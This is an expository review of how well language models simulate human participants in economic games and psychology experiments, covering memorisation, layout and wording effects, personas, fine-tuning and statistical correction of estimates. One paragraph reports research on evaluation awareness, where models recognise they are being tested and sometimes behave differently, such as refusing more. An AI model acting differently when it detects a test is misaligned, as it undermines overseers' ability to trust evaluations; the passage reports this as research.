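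A game that the model hasn't seen in training would be a stronger test. Teo proposes that researchers search the main public sources of training text for a game's payoffs and names before they give it to a model, so that they can't attribute unwelcome results to memory afterwards. According to a review cited by Hullman and colleagues, only one of 53 studies comparing models with people used new scenarios. That one study found that GPT-4 could predict effects in unpublished experiments, so memory cannot explain all the agreement between models and people.

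### A shared list that looked like a shared memory

A dispute over the naming game shows how hard it is to establish what a model remembers. In the game, players meet in random pairs, and each proposes a name without seeing the other's choice. Both gain if the names match. Human groups gradually settle on one name, even though no player sees the whole group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in 2025 that groups of language models do the same.

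*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that the models may have learned how such games end from published research. Barrie and Törnberg described the set-up to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it, but fewer correctly predicted how a whole group would converge.

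In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argued that a model cannot tell which name its group will choose just by recognising the game. All the models they asked also assumed they had a single partner. Repeating the first successful name makes sense with one partner, but in a large group it would leave different pairs stuck on different names. Small committed minorities could also overturn an established name, which would not be expected if the models were following a remembered script. The researchers conceded that models' memory may spoil tests of the ultimatum game. In their informal trials in early 2024, most models cited the published literature as the basis for their choices.

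Bin Tareaf ran the naming game with 24 copies of each model and a list of ten names. Six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. Full records survived for five of them, and in all five, both copies in each of the first twenty pairs chose the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf first concluded that the models were retrieving a convention instead of negotiating one.

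But every copy had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each copy its own random order, the five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree. They still settled on the same name as before, so they favoured that particular name and not just whichever came first. Qwen2.5-7B agreed on a name in only two of three runs, and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. The models were already able to negotiate, but didn't need to when every copy saw the same list.

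The original explanation was therefore wrong, although the models really had agreed quickly. Even with shuffled lists, they converged faster than a standard simulation of very simple players, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. In *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, Madden (2025) similarly warns that when models judge answers in a fixed order, they can appear to agree when they really prefer answers in a particular position. A shared order pushes every copy towards the same choice, so this kind of error has a consistent direction.

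### The same game with a different layout

SILICA also separates changes of form from changes of content. A change of form presents the same information differently, for example by putting a persona in a table or listing the two actions in the opposite order. A change of content alters the information or instructions the model receives, such as its persona, the size of the group or an instruction to reason step by step. Bin Tareaf also counts a lower temperature as a change of content, although temperature affects only how the software samples the answers.

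Changes in content significantly affected behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, while changes in form did so in 8 of 71. Sensitivity to content is often reasonable, since someone told to be selfish should cooperate less. Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B stopped cooperating altogether when given a self-interested persona. An instruction to reason step by step lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 percentage points, so it is hard to treat that instruction as a neutral detail of method.

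Changes in form mattered less often, but some had equally large effects. Groups of Phi3-mini agreed on a name in 90% of runs when the persona was written as a sentence and in none when it was written as a table. Swapping the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 points in Llama3.1-8B.

Reversing the order of the options could have changed the conclusion about Qwen3-14B. The model cooperated 85% of the time with the standard order, far above the human range of 20–50%, but about 27% of the time with the reversed order, which is within that range. If the model is biased toward one position in the list, averaging the two orders cancels the bias and gives 56%, still slightly above the human range. The same average for Llama3.1-8B is about 74%.

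Order effects only add noise if researchers vary the order of the options at random, but they bias results toward cooperation if models tend to choose the same position and researchers always put cooperation there. Bin Tareaf took the human figures from published experiments and did not run the altered versions with people, so the results don't show that models are more sensitive to layout than people are.

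The answer format also affects models' decisions. Wang and colleagues had four models make five kinds of decision in economic games, first by naming any amount and then by picking from 21 options. Changing the format significantly affected decisions in 55% of the combinations of model and decision, compared with 36% for changes of persona.

In a separate task, models divided money over 25 rounds and were scored on how consistent their choices were, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. Human averages in comparable experiments range from 0.86 to 0.98. When the models had to choose from a list, the score for Llama-3.1-8B's risky choices fell from 0.95 to 0.85. Putting all 25 questions in one prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.98 to 0.74. The larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, stayed close to 1 in both cases, so the awkward formats mainly made the small models look less rational.

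### One word that changes the meaning

A model's answers can depend too much on the layout of a question and still not reflect a change in its meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had agreed closely with people, making small changes to the text that greatly changed the meaning. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both versions.

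The table shows average ratings for some of the scenarios, before and after the change.

| Original and reworded action | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → +0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.6 → −1.4 | +3.9 → +3.8 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner → its key | +3.4 → −0.5 | +3.6 → +3.7 |
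| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → +1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

The rewording changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, but GPT-4o mini's by only 0.42. The average change was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained further on people's responses in psychology experiments. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher for the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 for the reworded ones.

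Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise to text that looks similar, whereas people respond to its meaning. The results for the two GPT models fit this explanation well, but the evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur. After correction for multiple tests, their ratings of the two versions were not significantly more alike than people's. All four models are old or small by 2026 standards, and some scenarios were deliberately absurd, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito".

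This kind of error consistently makes the effect of a change in wording too small. In survey experiments, GPT-4 made the opposite error and overestimated effects, perhaps because a whole message is harder to overlook than a single changed word. A model's agreement with people on familiar questions therefore does not show how it will respond when a researcher changes the questions.

### When one changed detail implies others

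An experimenter who changes only the price of a product assumes that everything else stays the same. This is true in a shop, where changing one price label doesn't change the other products on the shelf. But a language model has only the prompt, and may infer from the price what else the shop sells. Gui and Toubia (2023) describe this problem in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*.

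In one study, researchers asked GPT-4o mini to imagine buying 40 supermarket products at prices from zero to twice the normal price. When they asked the model to fill in missing details, raising a product's price led it to report a higher price on the customer's last visit, higher prices for competing products and a later expiry date. These links make sense in real shops, where prices tend to rise together. But they defeat the purpose of an experiment, which is to change one thing at a time.

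An invented example shows the effect on the results. Suppose the chance that a customer buys a drink is

50% − 10 percentage points × (price − competitor's price), with prices in dollars.

If a shop raises its price by $2 and the competitor does nothing, the chance that a customer chooses the shop falls by 20 percentage points. But if the model assumes that the competitor raises its price by 80 cents for each dollar of the shop's increase, it predicts a fall of only 4 points. The model could be entirely right about how customers choose and still give the wrong answer to the researcher's question.

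The distortion was large in the real study, in which Gui and Toubia put similar questions to 991 people from a representative US sample. People became less likely to buy as the price rose, but GPT-4o mini's simulated demand rose and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. The rise could occur if the simulated customers took a higher price as a sign of better quality, though the study does not show that this was the cause.

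Stating the missing details in the prompt helps only up to a point. When the researchers specified a fixed competitor's price in a prompt about Coca-Cola, the simulated customers always bought the drink if it cost no more than the competitor and never bought it if it cost more. Stating the competitor's price seems to have made the simulated customers give it far more weight than a real shopper would. Increasing the number of personal characteristics in the prompts from 14 to 30 first reduced the error and then increased it.

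Gui and Toubia argue that a better model would not solve the problem, because the same prompt can stand for two questions: what would customers do if an experimenter set this price, and what do customers usually do when they see this price? The right answers differ, so no model can give both in response to identical text. Gui and Toubia therefore told the models that the price had been drawn at random. This reduced the average error for every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, with reductions ranging from 1% to over 60%.

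With a new prompt that included information about random prices, GPT-4o mini's error in the predicted chance of buying fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, so most of the error remained. The new prompt also asked the model to predict customers' behaviour instead of playing a customer, and some of the improvement may have come from that change.

In pricing experiments, this problem can bias results in a consistent direction, because the inferred changes tend to offset the effect of a higher price. In other experiments, the direction is less predictable. For example, raising the stake in a dictator game from $10 to $10,000 might suggest a richer recipient, a business deal or a formal study, and each would affect giving differently.

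### Paid people and unpaid models

Economists usually pay participants according to their choices, but nobody can meaningfully pay a language model, so a prompt can only describe an imaginary payment. Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published experiments with models and found that four described such payments, six did not and two did so for only some tasks. In their own tests, removing the description did not substantially change how consistently the models chose. They did not report whether it changed how much the models gave away.

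Economists still disagree about how much real money changes people's behaviour. If it makes people less generous, models will look too generous beside paid participants, even if they match people who play for imaginary money. This bias would be largest in the dictator game, because giving there costs the player money and brings nothing back. But payment cannot explain every gap. In Gui and Toubia's study, people and the model both answered hypothetical questions, and their answers still differed sharply.

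Other parts of the task often change too. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), people and models played games that required them to anticipate an opponent. For the models, the researchers changed the rewards from points to cents and showed only the last ten rounds, as a rough substitute for human memory. In rock-paper-scissors, people faced opponents at three levels of skill, while each model faced only one. Limiting how much of the game a model sees could make it look slower to adapt, whatever its ability.

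### Which people are the benchmark?

An error in the human benchmark, even a random one from a small sample, shifts every model's gap in the same direction. A benchmark from a narrow population has the same effect, and most of SILICA's human figures come from university participants in a few regions. In the ultimatum game, eight of the twelve models offered more than the usual human average of 40%. Compared with a hypothetical population that offers half, only two models would offer more, three would match and seven would offer less.

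The benchmarks for punishment, the 11–20 game and the size of minority that can overturn a convention also rest on only one experiment each. The most recent of these experiments dates from 2018, and Bin Tareaf did not repeat any of them with new participants. While preparing SILICA, Bin Tareaf found and corrected two numbers from the 11–20 game that had been copied incorrectly.

Hullman and colleagues add that many well-known results in the behavioural sciences have failed to replicate, often because the original samples were too small. A model that does not reproduce such an effect may match how people actually behave. Few of the studies they reviewed considered this possibility. Journals tend to publish significant results, so published effects are more likely to be too large than too small. Across many unrelated experiments, the errors therefore cancel out less than they would if they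 were equally likely to go in either direction.

People can also remember research. Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the theoretical solution in coordination games. Comparing models with economics students could therefore make the models look less rational than comparing them with the general public would.

Replacing people altogether causes another problem when the right answer depends on the group. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views. In each run, the model output a preference and an estimate of the share of the group that would agree. The estimates were 4 to 19 percentage points too low, the reverse of the human effect.

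Bose treats the reversal as an artefact of low variation between runs. Each run was estimating agreement among other runs of the same model, which nearly always agreed. Suppose 95% of runs choose one option and each guesses that 80% will agree. That guess is 15 points too low, but it would be 20 points too high in a human group where 60% choose the option.

### When a model recognises a questionnaire

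People tend to give flattering answers about themselves when they know someone is assessing them. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found a similar pattern in models that are now old. They used a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied the number of items in each prompt.

GPT-4 rated itself 3.25 out of 5 for conscientiousness when each prompt contained one questionnaire item, and 4.20 when each contained twenty. Its score for neuroticism, a less desirable trait, fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across five traits, the scores moved by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations in the desirable direction. All the models tested showed this bias toward desirable answers, and it was generally stronger in the newer and larger ones.

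Several results suggest that recognising the questionnaire caused the shift. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey from just five items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect on a single item as asking five items at once. Paraphrasing the items made little difference, so the shift did not come simply from memorised wording. Reversing the items, so that agreement meant a less desirable answer, roughly halved the shift.

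This artefact has a clear direction and is large enough to reverse a comparison. If the human average for conscientiousness were 3.7, GPT-4 would score below it when given one item at a time and above it when given twenty at once. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, also reports that models avoid expressing less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but that these values appear in their answers to indirect questions.

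The same tendency could make models more generous in games, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did give more when told that a third party was watching. But a model that recognises a game may instead play selfishly, because that is the textbook solution. In SILICA, whether a model could name the game did not predict how it played.

Research on AI safety tests has also found that models can recognise a test without acting differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In one study, getting open reasoning models to mention that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour, while another found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. These tests mostly concern harmful requests, so the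 results may not apply to economic games.

### When the prompt names the experiment

Bose tested recognition directly in classic psychology experiments. Bose named the effect under study in some prompts and presented the same task as routine work in others. Each experiment also had a textbook version and a version with invented content. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, for example, people judge the length of lines after several actors all give the same wrong answer. The invented version replaced the lines with strings of symbols.

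The table shows results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, tested without a persona. The measures for framing, anchoring and sunk costs run from about 0 (no effect) to about 1.

| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: wrong answers | 37% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Framing: more caution about gains than losses | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
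| Anchoring: estimates pulled towards a given number | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk costs: continuing because of money already spent | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Naming the conformity experiment reversed the difference between the model and people. The model conformed less than people when the prompt presented an ordinary task, but more than twice as often as people when the prompt named the experiment. In some of the latter cases, it stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed with either prompt, so not all models show this effect.

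The name may work as an instruction as well as a reminder, since a prompt that mentions conformity reveals what the researcher is looking for. Bose has not yet tested a wrong name, which would help to separate these explanations. The framing effect was larger with invented content, so memory of the exact textbook result does not explain it, although the model could still have learned the general pattern. This comparison is tentative because Bose used only one scenario of each kind.

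Anchoring depended on what the model knew. The model ignored the suggested number when it already knew the answer, and copied the number almost exactly when the quantity was invented. Copying may be sensible when the prompt contains no other information. People fall between these extremes because they often know something about the answer but not enough to be sure.

The model showed no sunk cost effect in any version of the test, including those with different personas. This difference from people does not seem to depend on the model recognising the test or on familiar wording. However, the result comes from only one model, and the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping would be cheaper. With a less explicit description, the money already spent might influence the choice more.

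## Can the differences be corrected?

Researchers can narrow many of the gaps between models and people, but no method works for every experiment. Describing participants to a model by age, sex or education helps little. Instructions based on theory or on people's earlier behaviour help more, at least in similar games. Training on human data brings the spread of a model's answers closer to people's, even in new experiments. Only statistical correction guarantees an unbiased estimate, and it needs fresh human data each time.

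Attempts to correct the differences also provide evidence about their causes. If a new instruction removes a difference, the model could already produce the human behaviour but did not do so by default. If further training removes it, the difference is not a fixed limit of language models.

### Telling the model who it is

Personas can bring the average and spread of simulated answers close to those of people's answers and still misrepresent every person simulated. In an invented example, two equally large groups answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The groups average 40 and 60, and each has a standard deviation of 20, so the standard deviation across everyone is √(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4.

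Suppose a model is told each person's group and gives average answers of 30 for one group and 70 for the other, with a standard deviation of 5 within each. Its overall average is 50, the same as people's, and its overall standard deviation is √(5² + 20²) = 20.6, which is nearly the same. But the difference between the groups is twice as large as it is among people, and most of the disagreement within them is gone. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found both errors in models given demographic personas. More detailed personas can also make simulated people less distinct from one another.

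Binz and colleagues tested whether personas help models predict individuals, using the large set of psychology experiments on which they had compared base models with later versions. Before the transcript of each session, they inserted a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available. The effect on prediction was negligible, ranging from −0.02 to +0.02 standard deviations depending on the model. This was true of both base and instruction-trained models, even for experiments on development, in which behaviour does change with age.

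One reason may be that the transcript already contained the participant's earlier choices, which are probably a better guide to the next choice than age or education. The test therefore shows that personas add little to a record of behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about personas used alone. The 1,000 personas in the household spending survey had no such record, and most language models' answers were still too narrow.

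### Telling the model how to reason

A persona describes who someone is, but not how they make decisions. In *General Social Agents*, Benjamin Manning and John Horton gave GPT-4o instructions based on the theory of level-*k* reasoning and tested them in the 11–20 game. Without extra instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 shekels in 87% of 1,000 runs, while most people asked for 17 or 18.

Manning and Horton wrote ten instructions, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and ran each one 100 times. They then searched for the mixture of instructions that best matched the answers of the 108 people in the original experiment. The instruction quoted above and another that ranged from level 0 to level 5 together made up 81% of the mixture, while "You are Homo Economicus" received no weight. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human answers fell from 2.7 to 0.3.

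A good match to one dataset proves little, because some instruction will almost always reproduce it. Manning and Horton showed this with agents that each always picked its own fixed number. The right mixture of these agents matched the original data perfectly but did worse than plain GPT-4o on two variants of the game. A mixture of historical figures, 89% Julius Caesar, barely improved the match even to the original data. The level-*k* mixture reduced the divergence by 84% and 71% on the two variants, and by 53–73% on four new games that 955 people played.

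For a larger test, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for earning it. They drew 1,500 of these games at random and collected 4,249 usable human choices. On average, the level-*k* agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as plain GPT-4o did, 1.38 times as much as the game-theoretic equilibrium, and 1.48 times as much as a standard model of players who reason to different depths. Because the games were drawn at random, the average results apply to all 883,320 games, including those nobody has played.

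The advantage over guessing, which treats every number as equally likely, was smaller, at 1.22. Plain GPT-4o therefore did worse than guessing by a factor of about 1.26 (1.54/1.22), even though Manning and Horton had mixed 20% random play into its predictions.

The results suggest that GPT-4o constantly requests 19 by default, not because its reasoning is limited, as it could play at other levels when told to. Theory described the types of player, but the share of each type came from human data. The instruction also has to fit the task, since telling models to think of themselves as rational investors had hardly changed their answers to classic questions about bias.

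### Profiles taken from earlier behaviour

Na and colleagues based their instructions on what people had done in earlier experiments. One language model read each record of this behaviour and scored it from 0 to 10 on features from the research literature, citing evidence for every score. Another model then used the resulting profiles to play new games, and the researchers compared its results with those of new participants under new rules.

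They tested public goods games, three-player bargaining over chips whose values are private, and Manning and Horton's variants of the 11–20 game. The table shows how well the simulations matched the distribution of human results. A score of 0 means they did as well as a simple uninformed prediction, and 100 means they did as well as another human sample of the same size would be expected to do.

| Description given to the model | Public goods | Bargaining | 11–20 variants |
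|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best of three general persona collections | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| Profile with the best single feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Profile with two features | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| Profile with all features | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

In the public goods games, the most useful feature was how sharply a person cuts contributions after others free-ride or cause conflict. This fits the earlier finding that many models keep contributing in later rounds while people cut back. But each profile also included the evidence for its score, such as the person's past contributions. The simulating model may have copied those amounts instead of using the feature, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

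Adding features did not clearly help, and in bargaining the full profile did clearly worse than the single feature. The best feature also depended on which models wrote and used the profiles, so it may not be the trait that matters most in people.

Profiles sometimes made predictions worse when the type of game changed. A profile from the 11–20 variants lowered the public goods score from −1.0 to −68.0. Even within the 11–20 variants, the high score applies only to requests pooled across games with the same bonus rule. When Na and colleagues compared answers separately for each set of payoffs, the model did better with no profile. A simulation that predicted low requests in one game and high requests in another would get the pooled distribution right even if people did the reverse. The profiles therefore improved predictions of the overall mix of requests, but not of how people respond to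 a particular change in payoffs.

### Training on human decisions

Centaur is the best-known attempt to make a model more human-like through training. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The training text contained whole sessions, but the model was trained to predict only people's responses. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

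The researchers held back 10% of participants for testing. Centaur gave the choices these participants made a typical probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The corresponding average losses (the average negative logarithms of the probabilities) were 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

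It also improved on Llama in experiments that differed from its training data. One experiment replaced the usual story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another added a third option to a task with two. The hardest test used logic problems based on a law school admission exam, a subject that was not in the training data. On these problems, the typical probability it gave to a person's actual answer was 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

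Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. Suppose people repeat their last choice 90% of the time. A program that always predicts a repeat is right 90% of the time, but if it made the choices itself, it would never switch. Binz and colleagues therefore tested Centaur in three tasks where each new choice followed from its own earlier ones. In a task with two options and uncertain rewards, Centaur scored 54.1 points on average and people scored 52.8. The two averages passed an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points.

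*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) also tested Centaur on three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. Centaur predicted people's choices well, but its own behaviour differed systematically from theirs. Its success in some tasks therefore does not guarantee that it can replace participants in others.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing any mental process that produces it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that similar answers do not show that a system works like the human mind, so researchers should also compare the mechanisms. Researchers who only want good forecasts can accept an unexplained model, but a model that reaches human answers through a different process may fail when the task changes, as Centaur partly did when small edits reversed the meaning of moral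 scenarios.

Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's behaviour better after its extra training than before, by 0.28 standard deviations on new tasks from the larger 2026 dataset. Training models to follow instructions had made predictions worse by 0.11. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but their opposite signs suggest that the content of the training matters more than whether a model has had any.

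### Getting the spread back

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to survey experiments. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments, most with nationally representative American samples. They trained two small models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

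The table shows results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The distance is the Wasserstein distance as a share of the answer scale. Accuracy is 100% minus the average error for each person, also as a share of the scale.

| Source of predictions | Distance from people's distribution | Accuracy for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 0.205 | 72.9% |
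| Qwen2.5-14B trained to imitate people's answers | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B trained on contrasting pairs of people | 0.181 | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o shown five real answers to a similar question | 0.161 | 73.2% |
| *Resampled human data* | 0.125 | – |

Before training, Qwen's distribution was no closer to people's than a uniform guess was. Training on people's answers closed about two thirds of the gap between Qwen and the resampled human data. In the preprint, training reduced the distance by 26%, leaving it 13% below GPT-4o's. The conference abstract by Kolluri and colleagues gives 36% and 15%, but the preprint's percentages are safer because they follow directly from its published distances. The lead over GPT-4o shrinks to 6% when GPT-4o is first given five real answers.

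Individual accuracy fell, probably because uniform answers score better on measures of average error. Training on contrasting pairs, in which the model learned which of two people gave which answer, improved individual accuracy but did less to improve the distribution. Huang and colleagues report that training on more varied behavioural data can improve both, so the two aims may be compatible.

The largest gain came when the smaller model, Llama3-8B, was trained on other conditions of the same experiment. Its distance for unseen conditions fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. However, many treatments change answers only slightly, so a model could do well by repeating the distribution it learned from the other conditions, without predicting any effect of the new one.

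The experiments show that models with narrow answers can learn to give varied ones. This result and the wider spread of decision models' answers both support the view that much of the narrowness comes from how developers train assistants.

### Correcting the estimate instead of the model

A researcher can also leave the model as it is, measure its average error on a small human sample and correct the final estimate:

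corrected mean = mean model prediction over all cases + mean of (human answer − model prediction) over the cases with human data.

Suppose a researcher wants to know the average gift among 10,000 people. A model predicts each person's gift, and the predictions average 50 points. The researcher then picks 400 of the people at random and has them play. On average, they give 12 points less than the model predicted for them, so the corrected average is 50 − 12 = 38 points.

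The model's bias cancels because it enters the formula twice, with opposite signs. If every prediction were 20 points higher, the first term would be 70 and the second −32, still giving 38. The 400 people need to be chosen at random so that the model's average error for them matches its average error for all 10,000, apart from chance. If they were unusually generous volunteers who gave only 5 points less than predicted, the corrected mean would be 45 instead of 38, and recruiting more such volunteers would not fix the error.

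The estimate is therefore right on average even if the model is bad, but a bad model can make it less precise. Since the model predicts an answer for everyone, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the errors measured on the 400 people. If gifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the human answers alone give a standard error of 20/√400 = 1.0. The table shows the standard error after correction, assuming the predictions vary as much as the gifts.

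| Correlation between predictions and people's gifts | Simple correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 0.98 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the simple correction is less precise than ignoring the model. The researcher can instead use a weighted version, multiplying every prediction by a weight, here equal to the correlation, so that poor predictions count for less. Any weight chosen in advance keeps the estimate unbiased. The weighted correction improves precision as much as adding about 133 participants would at a correlation of 0.5, but only about 17 at 0.2. A model that predicts the same gift for everyone does not improve the estimate, because its prediction cancels out and leaves the average of the 400 people.

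The gain in precision depends on how well predictions correlate with individual people's answers. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 with the results of survey experiments was for average effects, so it does not imply a large gain. Hullman and colleagues also warn that gains may be modest when people's behaviour varies a lot.

The same method works for treatment effects. If the model predicts means of 50 with a message and 45 without it, its estimated effect is 5 points. If human data give corrections of −12 and −10, the corrected means are 38 and 35, and the corrected effect is 3 points.

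*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) derives a family of estimators for experiments of this kind. The estimators combine human answers for some cases with model predictions for all of them. Under stated conditions on the design, they give unbiased estimates of the average treatment effect even in small samples. The paper also works out when each version improves precision, including one that tunes the correction separately for each experimental condition. Van Loon and Kanopka's software helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

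Better prompts and further training offer no such guarantee. As Hullman and colleagues point out, a model that matched people in one experiment may still be biased in the next. They consider these methods useful for exploring ideas and designs, but recommend statistical correction for studies meant to confirm a hypothesis.

### When an old correction can be reused

If a model's bias is stable, a researcher can subtract it without collecting new human data. Suppose a model gave between 10 and 14 points more than people in every earlier dictator game, and 12 more on average. If it gives 50 in a similar new game, that suggests a human average of about 38. If the model had always given more than people, but by widely varying amounts, the human average would still probably be below 50.

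A bias that changes sign between games can't be used to correct results in a new game, so the researcher has to measure it again each time. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, Qwen3-32B cooperated in 95% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, at least 45 percentage points more than people usually do. In the first round of the public goods game, it contributed 15%, compared with 50% for people. Subtracting the 45 points from the first game would turn that contribution into an impossible −30%.

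Some biases multiply a difference instead of adding a fixed amount. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) uses human survey data to calibrate simulated answers, since models may get the direction of differences between groups right but exaggerate their size. GPT-4's predicted effects in 70 survey experiments were about twice the real ones on average, so halving its predictions would be a sensible first correction for similar surveys. Halving would work poorly for the published psychology and management experiments that GPT-4 repeated, because 29% of its effects there were already too small.

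A correction may also stop working when the developer releases a new model. Llama 2 cooperated more than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Llama 3 cooperated less, so subtracting Llama 2's bias from Llama 3's answers would have corrected for excess cooperation that Llama 3 did not show.
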